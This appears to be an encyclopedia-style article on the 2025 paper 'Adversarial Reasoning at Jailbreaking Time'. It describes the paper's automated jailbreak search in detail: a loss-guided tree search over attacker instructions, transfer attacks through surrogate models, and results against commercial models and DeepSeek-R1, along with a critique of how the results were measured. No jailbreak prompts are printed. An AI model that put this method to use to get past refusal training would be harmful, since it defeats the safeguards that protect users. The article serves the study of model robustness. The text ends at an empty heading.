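# "Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time" (2025): finding jailbreaks by test-time search

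## How the paper turns jailbreaking into a search

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), by Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, presents an automated method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained language model to produce content it is meant to refuse. Language models write the attacking prompts and revise them in rounds, each guided by a number read from the model under attack (the target model) or from a stand-in for it. In a summary for lay readers, Sabbaghi and colleagues claim that attackers are far better at breaking a model's defences when they treat the job as a reasoning problem than when they proceed by trial and error. They add that the method also works against models that spend extra computation on being safe.

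Mahdi Sabbaghi, George Pappas and Hamed Hassani of the University of Pennsylvania wrote *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* with Paul Kassianik and Amin Karbasi of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company owned by Cisco. They posted it on 3 February 2025 with a sixth author, Yaron Singer, who is not listed on the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver that July. They also revised the abstract, which first attributed their results to test-time computation in general and later to a loss signal that guides the computation. The later wording is more exact because the loss is the main difference between this method and two earlier ones, PAIR and TAP, which some of the same people helped develop.

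### Background

Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, much of it objectionable, and developers then train them to refuse harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this training as a repair after the fact, because the underlying model can still produce the harmful material. Earlier work on image classifiers had also shown that small changes to an input can drastically change a model's output. A jailbreak exploits both facts by finding a form of the request that the refusal training doesn't cover.

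Automated attacks come in two families. Token-space attacks edit individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The best known is Zou and colleagues' GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, evaluates a batch of them exactly and keeps the best. The suffixes are usually gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text can catch them.

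Semantic-space attacks use readable prompts instead. In PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, one language model (the attacker model) writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply amounts to a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker model sees the prompt, reply and verdict and tries again. The standard setting is 30 such conversations of at most three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries, compared with roughly 256,000 for GCG. TAP, which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tree of Attacks*, adds branching and pruning. The attacker model writes four variations of each prompt, an evaluator model discards those that have drifted off topic, and the ten best are kept each round. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP had an attack success rate (the share of test requests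 for which an attack finds a jailbreak) of 84%, compared with 48% without branching.

The paper also draws on work on mathematics problems. Test-time compute is computation done while a model is in use, as opposed to during training. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides the ways of using it into two parts, a proposer that generates candidate answers and a verifier that scores them. The simplest arrangement, best-of-N sampling, draws N independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A process reward model is a verifier that scores every intermediate step, so a search can abandon a bad line of reasoning early. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used reward models to pick the best of 500 sampled solutions and found that models trained on step-level labels clearly outperformed models trained only on outcomes.

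### What a verdict leaves out

Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute the weakness of PAIR and TAP to their feedback. A verdict of "jailbroken" or "not jailbroken" doesn't show which of two failed prompts came closer to succeeding. Nearly every prompt fails against a well-defended target, so nearly every verdict is the same and the search has no signal to guide it.

PAIR passes the target's whole reply back to the attacker model, and TAP's evaluator grades replies from 1 to 10 and uses the grades to decide which prompts to keep. But finer grading by a judge seems to help little. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the ten-point scale with a yes/no one, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request out of 50. A plausible reason is that a judge has only the text of the reply to go on, and two flat refusals read much alike. Yet the target may have given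 a compliant answer a probability of one in forty after the first prompt and one in a million after the second. "Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time" proposes reading that probability directly.

Outcome-only feedback can be useful in other settings. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model only for judging final answers correctly, and argues that this also improves the model's checking of individual steps. That works over a long training run with many successes and failures to compare, but a jailbreak search deals with a single request and may produce no success until it ends.

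### The loss

The measure itself comes from GCG. For each harmful request the attacker fixes an opening in advance, a sentence in which the target agrees to the request and restates it. Call its tokens y₁, y₂, … yₗ. The loss of a prompt is the negative log-probability that the target begins its answer with exactly this opening:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how unlikely the next token of the opening is under the target model, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A loss of zero would mean the target is certain to begin its response with this opening. If the opening has ten tokens and the target gives each a probability of 0.69, the loss is about 3.7.

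Zou and colleagues give two reasons for aiming at an opening rather than the harmful answer itself. A request has many possible answers, and the target may never choose the one the attacker wrote down. They also wanted a single suffix that would work for many requests, which rules out a goal specific to one. They expected that a model that had started to comply would usually continue. The opening has to restate the request because a prompt could otherwise get the model to agree by telling it to forget the question and do something harmless.

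Computing the loss takes one forward pass. The attacker runs the prompt and the fixed opening through the target and reads the probability of each token in the opening, so the target doesn't have to generate any text. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass through the model's weights, but it indicates which changes to the input would lower the loss. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't use gradients. They rely on what they call "bandit information", meaning that they learn the loss for each prompt they try and nothing about the others. The method still needs the target's token probabilities, which anyone can read from an open-weight model but which many commercial services withhold. For those services, the authors take the loss from open-weight surrogate models.

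The paper illustrates the loss with two prompts for the same request, one scoring 3.7 and the other 5.9. If these are sums of natural logarithms, as the formula suggests, the target begins with the compliant opening about 2.5% of the time after the first prompt and about 0.27% of the time after the second, a ratio of e^2.2, or roughly nine. If they were averages per token, the gap would be much larger. With probabilities this low, the target would most likely refuse both prompts and a judge would mark both as failures, but the loss still ranks the first as better.

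### One round

The method revises the attacker model's instructions, which the authors call the reasoning string, rather than the prompt itself. The attacker model reads the string and writes prompts, so the problem is to find a string that leads it to write a prompt that works. PAIR also fits this description, as the authors point out, since its growing record of attempts and replies serves as the string. The two methods differ in how they change the string.

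In each round, the attacker model first writes 16 prompts from the current string. It samples them with considerable randomness because the method depends on variety. The method then ranks the prompts by loss, from best to worst.

Next, a second model, the feedback model, receives a random half of the 16 prompts, spread across the whole range and ordered from best to worst. It doesn't need access to the target's internals. Its task is to explain in words why each prompt is a better attack than the next, and to name any pattern that runs through the ranking. The poor prompts are useful here because, although the best prompt is the most likely to succeed, comparing the others can be more instructive.

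A third model, the refiner, uses that feedback to rewrite the reasoning string. Rewriting keeps the string from growing every round and filling with contradictory comments, as it would if each piece of feedback were simply appended, which would be easier. The idea of a refiner comes from work on "textual gradients", in which written criticism takes the place of the gradient used in ordinary optimisation. The method computes no derivatives, but the criticism indicates a direction in which the next batch of prompts should move.

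The feedback and refinement steps run eight times in parallel, each on a different selection of prompts, so one string produces eight revised strings. In the experiments, a single language model serves as attacker, feedback model and refiner. This keeps the comparison with PAIR and TAP fair, because the new method does not rely on a stronger model.

### The tree search

Each round produces eight new strings, which form a tree. To choose where to search next, the method scores each string by its best prompt, taking the negative of the lowest loss among the string's 16 prompts. Using the best prompt rather than the average suits an attacker, who needs only one prompt to work.

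A buffer holds up to 32 of the highest-scoring strings. Each round, the search removes the best string from the buffer, expands it into eight children, scores them and adds them to the buffer, dropping the lowest scorers if the buffer overflows. If all the children score worse than an older string in the buffer, the search backtracks and expands the older string next.

In a smaller version of the search with invented scores, the buffer holds three strings and each expansion produces two children. String A has a score of −3.7, as it would if its best prompt were the better one in the paper's illustration.

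| Point in the search | Buffer, best first | Expanded next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A (−3.7), B (−4.1), C (−5.0) | A |
| After expanding A | B (−4.1), A1 (−4.6), A2 (−4.9) | B |
| After expanding B | B1 (−2.9), B2 (−4.4), A1 (−4.6) | B1 |

A looked best at first, but its revisions scored worse. The feedback may have reflected a pattern that appeared in one batch by chance. A greedy search that always followed the newest branch would continue from A1, at −4.6. This search returns to B, which had been available since the start, and finds a child at −2.9. By the formula, that corresponds to a 5.5% chance of the compliant opening, a little more than twice A's.

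TAP also searched a tree and kept its highest-scoring prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues write that TAP-T, the version they compare against, prunes only prompts that no longer ask for the original content, but Mehrotra and colleagues describe a second pruning step in TAP, based on the evaluator's scores. The tree is therefore less new than the comparison implies. The new features are that the branches are instructions rather than prompts, and that the number used to choose between them comes from inside a model.

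### What a search costs

The search runs for 15 rounds per task and sends the target 16 prompts a round, for a total of 240 queries. Scoring the eight children takes another 128 loss evaluations a round, because each child needs its own 16 prompts and their losses. The paper gives a total of 1,920 loss evaluations, which matches 15 rounds, but its formula, 8 × (15 − 1) × 16, gives 1,792, which matches 14. The formula most likely leaves out the last round because the search ends before using that round's children.

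The discrepancy is small, but the loss evaluations are easy to overlook. The method can use up to 2.7 times PAIR's maximum of 90 queries, but the total is closer to 2,000 if we count every time the target processes a prompt. These extra passes take less compute because the target does not have to write a reply, and the total is still far below GCG's 256,000. Still, each of the "just 15 iterations" in the lay summary involves many passes. Later studies examine whether so much structure is worthwhile compared with simply drawing more samples.

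### How far the analogy with reasoning goes

The paper presents the loss as a counterpart to a process reward model, and in some respects it is one. It gives work in progress a graded score, which the search uses to choose what to develop and what to drop. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this to help, with a formal argument that methods with access to some form of verification make better use of added test-time compute than methods without any. The loss also needs no training, whereas a process reward model has to learn its scores from human labels or heuristics, and a learned scorer can be biased or badly calibrated, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out.

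The word "step" fits less well, because each reasoning string is a complete set of instructions that yields complete prompts and is replaced by the next string, whereas a step in a mathematical proof is a part of the answer that later steps build on. Mehrotra and colleagues had already remarked that writing a jailbreak "does not decompose into individual steps", so they thought tree-of-thought methods did not carry over directly. Adversarial reasoning is probably closer to sequential revision in the work of Snell and colleagues, where a model improves a finished answer several times. It adds a graded score and the option of going back to an earlier draft.

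More importantly, the loss estimates whether the target will begin with a particular sentence, whereas a good process reward model estimates whether a line of reasoning will end in a correct answer. A target can begin with that sentence and then supply something vague or harmless, or begin with a refusal and comply afterwards. Searching hard against an imperfect score also tends to exploit its flaws. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the standing weakness of process rewards, which are denser than outcome rewards but easier to game if badly specified. Snell and colleagues found that even plain best-of-N sampling exploited a process reward model that they had trained on a public dataset. Taking the score directly from the target removes the errors of a learned scorer, but a likely opening still may not lead to a harmful answer. The method therefore keeps a separate judge, which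 reads the target's full reply and decides whether a jailbreak has occurred. The loss only guides the search, and the experiments have to show how well it predicts the judge's decision.

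## Experiments on open-weight models

Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried the method on open-weight models, whose token probabilities they could read directly. They drew 50 requests at random from the 200 standard ones in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of requests that most people would not want a public model to fulfil. The five target models have seven or eight billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are Meta's chat models with ordinary refusal training. Researchers had hardened the other three, Llama-3-8B-RR, Mistral-7B-v2-RR and R2D2, against jailbreaks. All five ran at temperature zero, which removes randomness, so the same prompt should always get the same reply.

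The new method and its closest rivals, PAIR and TAP-T, all used Mixtral-8x7B as the attacker model. PAIR and TAP-T normally use a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, so this choice raises their scores.

A reply had to pass two checks to count as a jailbreak. First, the HarmBench judge, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the purpose, classified each reply. Mazeika and colleagues designed it to count any clear attempt at the harmful task, even one that contains faulty code, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards and not its competence. Sabbaghi and colleagues gave it slightly modified instructions, under which vague or very short answers fail. Three jailbreaking experts then reviewed every flagged reply, and all three had to agree that it was a jailbreak. The experts were not told which method had produced a reply, but the blinding was only partial because they saw the prompts, and a string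 of gibberish at the end of a prompt is easy to recognise as a token-space attack.

### Success rates

The conference version of the paper compares seven methods. Adaptive Attack combines a hand-written template with random search over tokens. Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo do extensive work in advance to build a stock of attack strategies.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-RR | Mistral-7B-v2-RR | R2D2 |
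|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reasoning | 60% | 88% | 44% | 70% | 100% |
| TAP-T | 48% | 76% | 32% | 40% | 100% |
| PAIR | 34% | 66% | 22% | 32% | 98% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36% | 62% | 26% | 40% | 84% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 20% | 26% | 14% | 30% | 70% |
| Adaptive Attack | 48% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| GCG | 32% | 44% | 2% | 6% | 0% |

Adversarial reasoning has the highest success rate on three targets and ties with TAP-T on R2D2. On Llama-3-8B it comes second to Adaptive Attack, which succeeded on every request against that model but on none against its hardened version, Llama-3-8B-RR. Adversarial reasoning leads TAP-T by 12 percentage points, or six requests, on both ordinary Llama models and on Llama-3-8B-RR, and by 30 points on Mistral-7B-v2-RR.

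The AutoDAN-Turbo row deserves less weight than the others. In the first version of the paper, Sabbaghi and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce AutoDAN-Turbo's results with the official code, even after switching the attacker to Mixtral. The conference version keeps the same three AutoDAN-Turbo figures.

### Queries per success

Sabbaghi and colleagues report that their method takes an average of 48 queries per success across the five targets, compared with 33 for PAIR and 20 for TAP-T. Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo need about 6,000 and 60,000, mostly for preparation before the attack.

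These figures almost certainly leave out failed searches. Going by the table, 69 of the method's 250 searches failed. If each ran to its limit of 240 queries, the failures used 16,560 queries, or about 91 for each of the 181 successes. The same calculation for PAIR, at its standard limit of 90 queries, gives about 89. Including failures brings the totals to roughly 140 queries per success for adversarial reasoning and 120 for PAIR, so the gap is proportionally smaller than in the published figures. But neither total includes the loss evaluations, which only adversarial reasoning needs.

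### Two different defences

Sabbaghi and colleagues describe both R2D2 and Llama-3-8B-RR as adversarially trained against token-level attacks. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, and R2D2 is a clear case. To train it, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 GCG attacks. At each training step, they improved eight of them with five steps of GCG against the current model, then trained the model to make the compliant opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. They also trained it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. GCG's success rate was 5.9% against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which work quite differently from GCG.

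Success rates on R2D2 can show little improvement from the new method, because PAIR already broke the model on 98% of requests and TAP-T on all of them. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, whereas adversarial reasoning reduced it to zero. R2D2's training had made the compliant opening unlikely after gibberish suffixes, but not after readable prompts.

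The two RR models use representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, present it as an alternative to adversarial training, and it does not require training against any particular attack. It works on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Call these h for the original model and h′ for the model in training. Two terms make up the training loss:

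- on harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))
- on ordinary text: ‖h − h′‖

The harmful-text term falls to zero when the new representations are at right angles to the old ones, so the model can no longer use them to continue a harmful answer. The ordinary-text term keeps representations of ordinary text close to the originals. When a rerouted model starts on a harmful answer, its output tends to become incoherent.

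This should be a hard case for a method that aims at a compliant opening. Zou, Phan and colleagues also tested prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. Prefilling worked on 84.9% of requests with ordinary Llama-3-8B but on only 3.3% with the rerouted version, so even a guaranteed compliant opening almost never led the rerouted version to give a harmful answer. Adversarial reasoning still reached 44% and 70% on the RR models, which is the strongest white-box evidence in its favour.

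*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) had already reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit-breaker models. Its attack manipulated the numerical encoding of the input, which requires more access to the model than sending a prompt.

### Whether the loss is a good guide

The lowest loss, averaged over the 50 requests, falls until about the tenth round and then fluctuates. On Llama-3-8B-RR it stays far above its level on ordinary Llama-3-8B, and successful replies do not begin with the chosen opening. In some, the model refuses first and then complies. Successful searches still had a lower average loss than failed ones. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that the loss is useful for ranking prompts even when it is high.

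The comparison is weaker than it looks because it is between different requests. A request that the target model barely resists will tend to have a low loss and be easy to jailbreak, however the search proceeds. The first version of the paper reports that successful attempts both started and ended with lower losses, so part of the gap existed before any feedback. A better test would compare prompts for the same request and check whether those with lower losses succeed more often.

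Another experiment examined whether the feedback moves the attacker model in the right direction. For each of 16 prompts, Sabbaghi and colleagues compared the attacker's probability of writing that prompt under the old reasoning string S and under the revised string S′:

Δ = log P(prompt | S) − log P(prompt | S′)

A low Δ means that the revision made the prompt more likely. If the feedback works, Δ should be lowest for the best prompt and rise steadily towards the worst. Averaged over 100 revisions, with Vicuna attacking Llama-3-8B-RR, Δ rose roughly in this way but dipped for the two worst prompts. "Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time" attributes the dip to language models' tendency to pay most attention to the end of a long text, where those two prompts appeared. The result shows that information about the ranking reaches the new instructions, but not how much this helps to produce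 jailbreaks.

An experiment in the appendix addresses that more directly. "Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time" repeats the search on ten requests for which the method had already broken Llama-3-8B-RR after at least one round of feedback, but gives the feedback model the prompts in the wrong order. The method succeeded on five of the ten requests when the order was reversed and on four when it was shuffled.

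The ten requests were chosen because the method had succeeded on them, so the score for the correct order was 10/10 by construction. The attacker model samples its prompts at random, and a second run with the correct order might also have failed on some of them. Without that rerun, it is unclear how much of the drop from ten comes from the bad feedback and how much from ordinary variation. The search still worked about half the time with misleading feedback, so producing many varied prompts and keeping the strings that score best probably accounts for a good part of the method's success.

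### More rounds and a weaker attacker

PAIR normally runs for three rounds. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran it for 15 against Llama-2-7B, but it found only two more jailbreaks after the third round, 11% of its total. Adversarial reasoning found 37% of its jailbreaks after that point. These percentages imply that the two methods were close after three rounds, with about 16 jailbreaks for PAIR and 19 for adversarial reasoning, and that most of the final gap opened later. On Llama-3-8B-RR, adversarial reasoning found 57% of its jailbreaks after the third round.

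"Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time" attributes the result to PAIR drifting away from the original request after a few refusals to avoid being refused again. This fits the data, although PAIR was never strong in long conversations because its designers built it around many short ones.

The largest gap in the open-weight experiments appeared when the authors replaced Mixtral with Vicuna as the attacker against Llama-3-8B:

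| Attacker model | PAIR | TAP-T | Adversarial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 20% | 18% | 64% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66% | 76% | 88% |

With the weaker model, adversarial reasoning did almost as well as PAIR did with the stronger one. Sabbaghi and colleagues interpret this as test-time compute making up for a less capable model, as Snell and colleagues had found in mathematics. The gap is too large to be chance. But PAIR and TAP-T give the attacker elaborate instructions, while the new method starts from very simple ones, which may be easier for a weak model to follow. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of simpler instructions from the effect of the search.

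### How precise the figures are

With 50 requests per target, each request changes the rate by two percentage points. The paper's main table has no error bars, so the 95% intervals below are calculated from its published rates, using Wilson intervals for the rates and a normal approximation for the differences.

| Target | Adversarial reasoning | TAP-T | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60% (46 to 72) | 48% (35 to 61) | 12 (−7 to 31) |
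| Llama-3-8B | 88% (76 to 94) | 76% (63 to 86) | 12 (−3 to 27) |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 44% (31 to 58) | 32% (21 to 46) | 12 (−7 to 31) |
| Mistral-7B-v2-RR | 70% (56 to 81) | 40% (28 to 54) | 30 (11 to 49) |

Only the result on Mistral-7B-v2-RR clearly rules out a tie. The other three results are all in the same direction, which is some evidence, but none would be convincing alone.

The calculation treats the two methods as if each had faced its own sample of requests. If they faced the same 50, results for each request would be more informative. On Llama-3-8B-RR, adversarial reasoning broke 22 requests and TAP-T broke 16. If adversarial reasoning broke all of TAP-T's 16 and six more, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time between equally good methods. If it instead broke 11 that TAP-T missed and missed five that TAP-T broke, the figure would be about 21%. The published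 percentages would be the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish between them.

### Errors by the judge

Judge errors add to the uncertainty from sampling. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench judge with human labels on 596 replies. The judge caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but only 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. Roughly a sixth of the successes counted by this judge alone would therefore be false, making the success rate too high.

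Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels for the outputs of several attacks and found that four automated judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance. However, they labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the finding applies only to doubtful cases. They add that circuit-breaker models may be even harder to judge, because these models produce incoherent text when the defence is triggered.

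The expert review in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* is therefore most valuable for the RR results. The review already removes false positives, so scaling the success rate down by the judge's precision, as Gao suggests, would correct for the same error twice. The experts did not check replies that the judge had labeled harmless, but Gao's figures suggest that the judge misses few harmful ones.

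### Comparing success rates

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the attack and the target have the same names. Zou, Phan and colleagues reported 2.1% for TAP-T on Llama-3-8B-RR, while Sabbaghi and colleagues found 32%. On ordinary Llama-3-8B, the two figures are 17.4% and 76%. Most of this second gap probably comes from the attacker model, since TAP-T scored 18% when Sabbaghi and colleagues used Vicuna as the attacker. GCG has no attacker model, and the two papers report nearly the same rate for it, 44.5% and 44%. Comparing the new method's 44% on Llama-3-8B-RR with the earlier paper's 2.1% for TAP-T would greatly overstate the improvement.

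Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for a fair comparison: the rates must refer to the same quantity, and the measurements must be accurate. They give the example of a paper that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The 89% counted a request as broken if the best of 392 replies passed, while GCG had a single reply per request. If each attempt has a probability p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

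1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, this gives 60% for PAIR's limit of 90 attempts and 91% for adversarial reasoning's limit of 240. In principle, the larger budget could produce a big gap even if adversarial reasoning searched no better than PAIR.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much such choices matter. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack beat a story-based one by 64% to 32%. When they limited both attacks to five replies per request and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. They also sent unchanged harmful requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. Their strictest automated judge found at least one harmful reply for half the requests, but none when the model answered each request only once.

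Baseline results also depend on the settings used. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on an ordinary Mistral-7B with three standard instruction templates and one to three rounds. The best combination succeeded on 69% of requests and the average one on 39.7%, while at least one combination succeeded on 88% of requests. A PAIR success rate from a single configuration may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by trying a few.

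Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using the same judge throughout and giving PAIR and TAP-T the same attacker model as their own method. Their targets also ran at temperature zero, so resending a prompt would not have helped. The budgets still differ, and 240 differently worded prompts give 240 chances to succeed. The longer PAIR run suggests that budget is not the whole explanation, because 12 more rounds produced only two more successes. But PAIR's prompts within a conversation build on one another and may repeat the same mistakes. The paper does not include a run that draws an equal number of fresh prompts from the starting instructions without feedback.

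## Tests on commercial models and DeepSeek-R1

Most commercial services withhold the token probabilities that the search needs. OpenAI disclosed a few, and other researchers had tried to reconstruct the full probabilities from them, but Sabbaghi and colleagues treated GPT-4o as closed because OpenAI could stop disclosing them. They also treated Meta's Llama-3.1-405B as closed. Its weights are public, but the model was too large for their hardware, and the company that ran it for them did not provide the full probabilities.

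For these targets, the attacker uses a transfer attack, running the search on an open-weight surrogate and then trying the resulting prompts on the real target. In one-shot transfer, the attacker sends only the prompt that worked on the surrogate or had the lowest loss there. In multi-shot transfer, the attacker sends all 240 prompts from the search, a judge reads each reply, and the attack counts as successful if any prompt works. Multi-shot transfer makes sense because the surrogate's loss is only a rough guide to the target, so a prompt that did worse on the surrogate may succeed on the target when the best one fails.

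Sabbaghi and colleagues used three surrogates from their open-weight experiments: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B-RR and R2D2. They ran the search on each one separately, then on the average of the three losses:

L = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃) / 3

A prompt usually has to do fairly well on all three surrogates to get a low average loss, so it is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. With a plain average, though, the surrogate whose loss varies most has the most influence on the ranking. If R2D2's loss falls close to zero, as it did in the open-weight experiments, the ranking depends mostly on the other two.

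### Transfer results

All six targets date from 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. The table gives the best result among the three surrogates for one-shot transfer and for multi-shot transfer from a single surrogate.

| Target | PAIR | TAP-T | One-shot, best surrogate | Multi-shot, best surrogate | Multi-shot, averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 28% | 4% | 18% | 36% |
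| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 18% | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 42% | 94% | 86% |
| o1-preview | 16% | 20% | 14% | 30% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 92% | 90% | 56% | 96% | 96% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

One-shot transfer did worse than PAIR on every target except Cygnet, where both scored zero. The comparison favors PAIR, which sends many prompts and adapts them to the target's replies, while one-shot transfer sends only one. Still, the one-shot results show how much the multi-shot results depend on the number of attempts. With R2D2 as the surrogate, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 42% to 90% when the attacker sent all the prompts instead of one.

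Sabbaghi and colleagues give no query limits for PAIR and TAP-T in their account of the transfer experiments. If PAIR ran at its standard limit of 90 queries, the new method had 2.7 times as many attempts. Suppose that PAIR breaks a share r of requests in 90 queries, that all requests are equally hard and that attempts are independent. With 240 queries it would then break

1 − (1 − r)^(240/90)

This gives 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 81% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 92% for GPT-4o, all higher than the new method's rates with the averaged loss. For o1-preview it gives 37%, well below the new method's 56%. The assumptions overstate PAIR's rates, because real requests differ in difficulty and PAIR gained little from extra rounds against Llama-2-7B. Even so, o1-preview is the only one of these four models where a larger budget clearly doesn't explain the new method's lead over PAIR.

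Every multi-shot run in the table could send the same number of prompts, so the runs can be compared at equal budgets. On o1-preview, the attack using the averaged loss broke 56% of requests, compared with 30% for the best single surrogate. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 36%, compared with 18%. The three single-surrogate runs together broke at most 60% of requests on o1-preview and 42% on Claude, assuming no overlap between them. The averaged loss came close to those limits with a third of their combined prompt budget, which is good evidence that the choice of loss matters on these two models.

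Averaging the loss across surrogate models did not help on the other targets. The 94% that Sabbaghi and colleagues highlight for GPT-4o was achieved with Llama-2-7B as the only surrogate, and the 66% for Gemini with only R2D2. An attacker would not know in advance which surrogate to pick. With the averaged loss, the new method succeeded on one fewer request out of 50 than TAP-T on GPT-4o. Its four-request lead over TAP-T on Claude could easily be chance.

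The content filters on o1-preview and Gemini also added randomness, since they could block a prompt on one try and let it through on the next. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore repeated a blocked query three times before accepting the refusal. On o1-preview, prompts from Llama-2-7B succeeded on 10% of requests in one-shot transfer but only 6% in multi-shot transfer, although sending more prompts should not lower the rate. The filters' randomness may explain the difference, which is only two requests.

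Cygnet is a variant of Llama-3-8B-RR with a strict safety filter. The filter blocked nearly every attempt, and the search succeeded on only one request, or 2%. The search had succeeded on 44% of requests against Llama-3-8B-RR, but there it had direct access to the model's loss, so the gap doesn't measure the filter's effect alone.

To test whether a stronger attacker model could replace feedback based on the loss, Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the attacker. The attack succeeded on 16% of requests against each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, no better than PAIR's rates in the main table. They conclude that loss-based feedback is necessary to jailbreak stronger models. That goes too far, because the experiment covers one reasoning model in one attack design, and a different design might make better use of the model's abilities.

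### The DeepSeek-R1 report

DeepSeek-R1 was also the target in the team's most widely reported test. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model with public weights in January 2025. It rivalled OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. On 31 January, Cisco published a post about the test, in which the same six researchers attacked R1 on 50 HarmBench requests and succeeded on all of them for less than $50.

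A few days later, Sabbaghi and colleagues included the result in the first version of their paper and explained that they had used the averaged surrogate loss. Under the multi-shot rule, 100% means that at least one prompt worked for each request, so R1 could have refused most of the prompts and still received that score. Some press coverage confused the 50 requests with the much larger number of prompts. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported that every jailbreak attempt had succeeded.

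The researchers ran no other attack on R1 for comparison because, as they explain in the first version, they lacked the time and resources. The result therefore shows that R1's safeguards were weak, but not how much the search contributed. Much simpler attacks also worked. Fortune (2025) reported that Kela, a threat intelligence company, had already jailbroken R1 in a wide range of scenarios, and that a known trick of assigning the model an evil persona was enough.

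Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and named reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation. The evidence for this is thin. As Cisco explains in its post, distillation produces smaller models from R1, so it cannot have weakened R1 itself. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason, yet o1-preview was one of the more resistant models. Llama-3.1-405B is not a reasoning model and was expensive to train, but attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time, on only two fewer requests than for R1. Futurism noted how close the two results were, and readers made similar objections under Cisco's post. One suggested that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety, which would explain the result equally well.

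To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their training. The first version of the paper repeated the suggestion about training. The conference version dropped it and kept only the conclusion that R1 lacks robust guardrails.

The published attack success rates for o1-preview also differ. SecurityWeek and Dyos give 26% from Cisco's report, whereas *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* gives 56%. Cisco wrote that o1 blocks a majority of adversarial attacks, but a rate of 56% means the researchers found a jailbreak for more than half of the requests. In Cisco's comparison of R1 with other models, o1-preview would be the most resistant at 26% but falls behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 56%.

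Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. In the post, Cisco describes the test method as similar to the one in AI Defense, a product it sells, and recommends that companies buy guardrails from third parties. This is a reason to treat the explanation and the recommendation more cautiously than the measurement, though it does not make the measurement wrong.

### Later tests of DeepSeek's models

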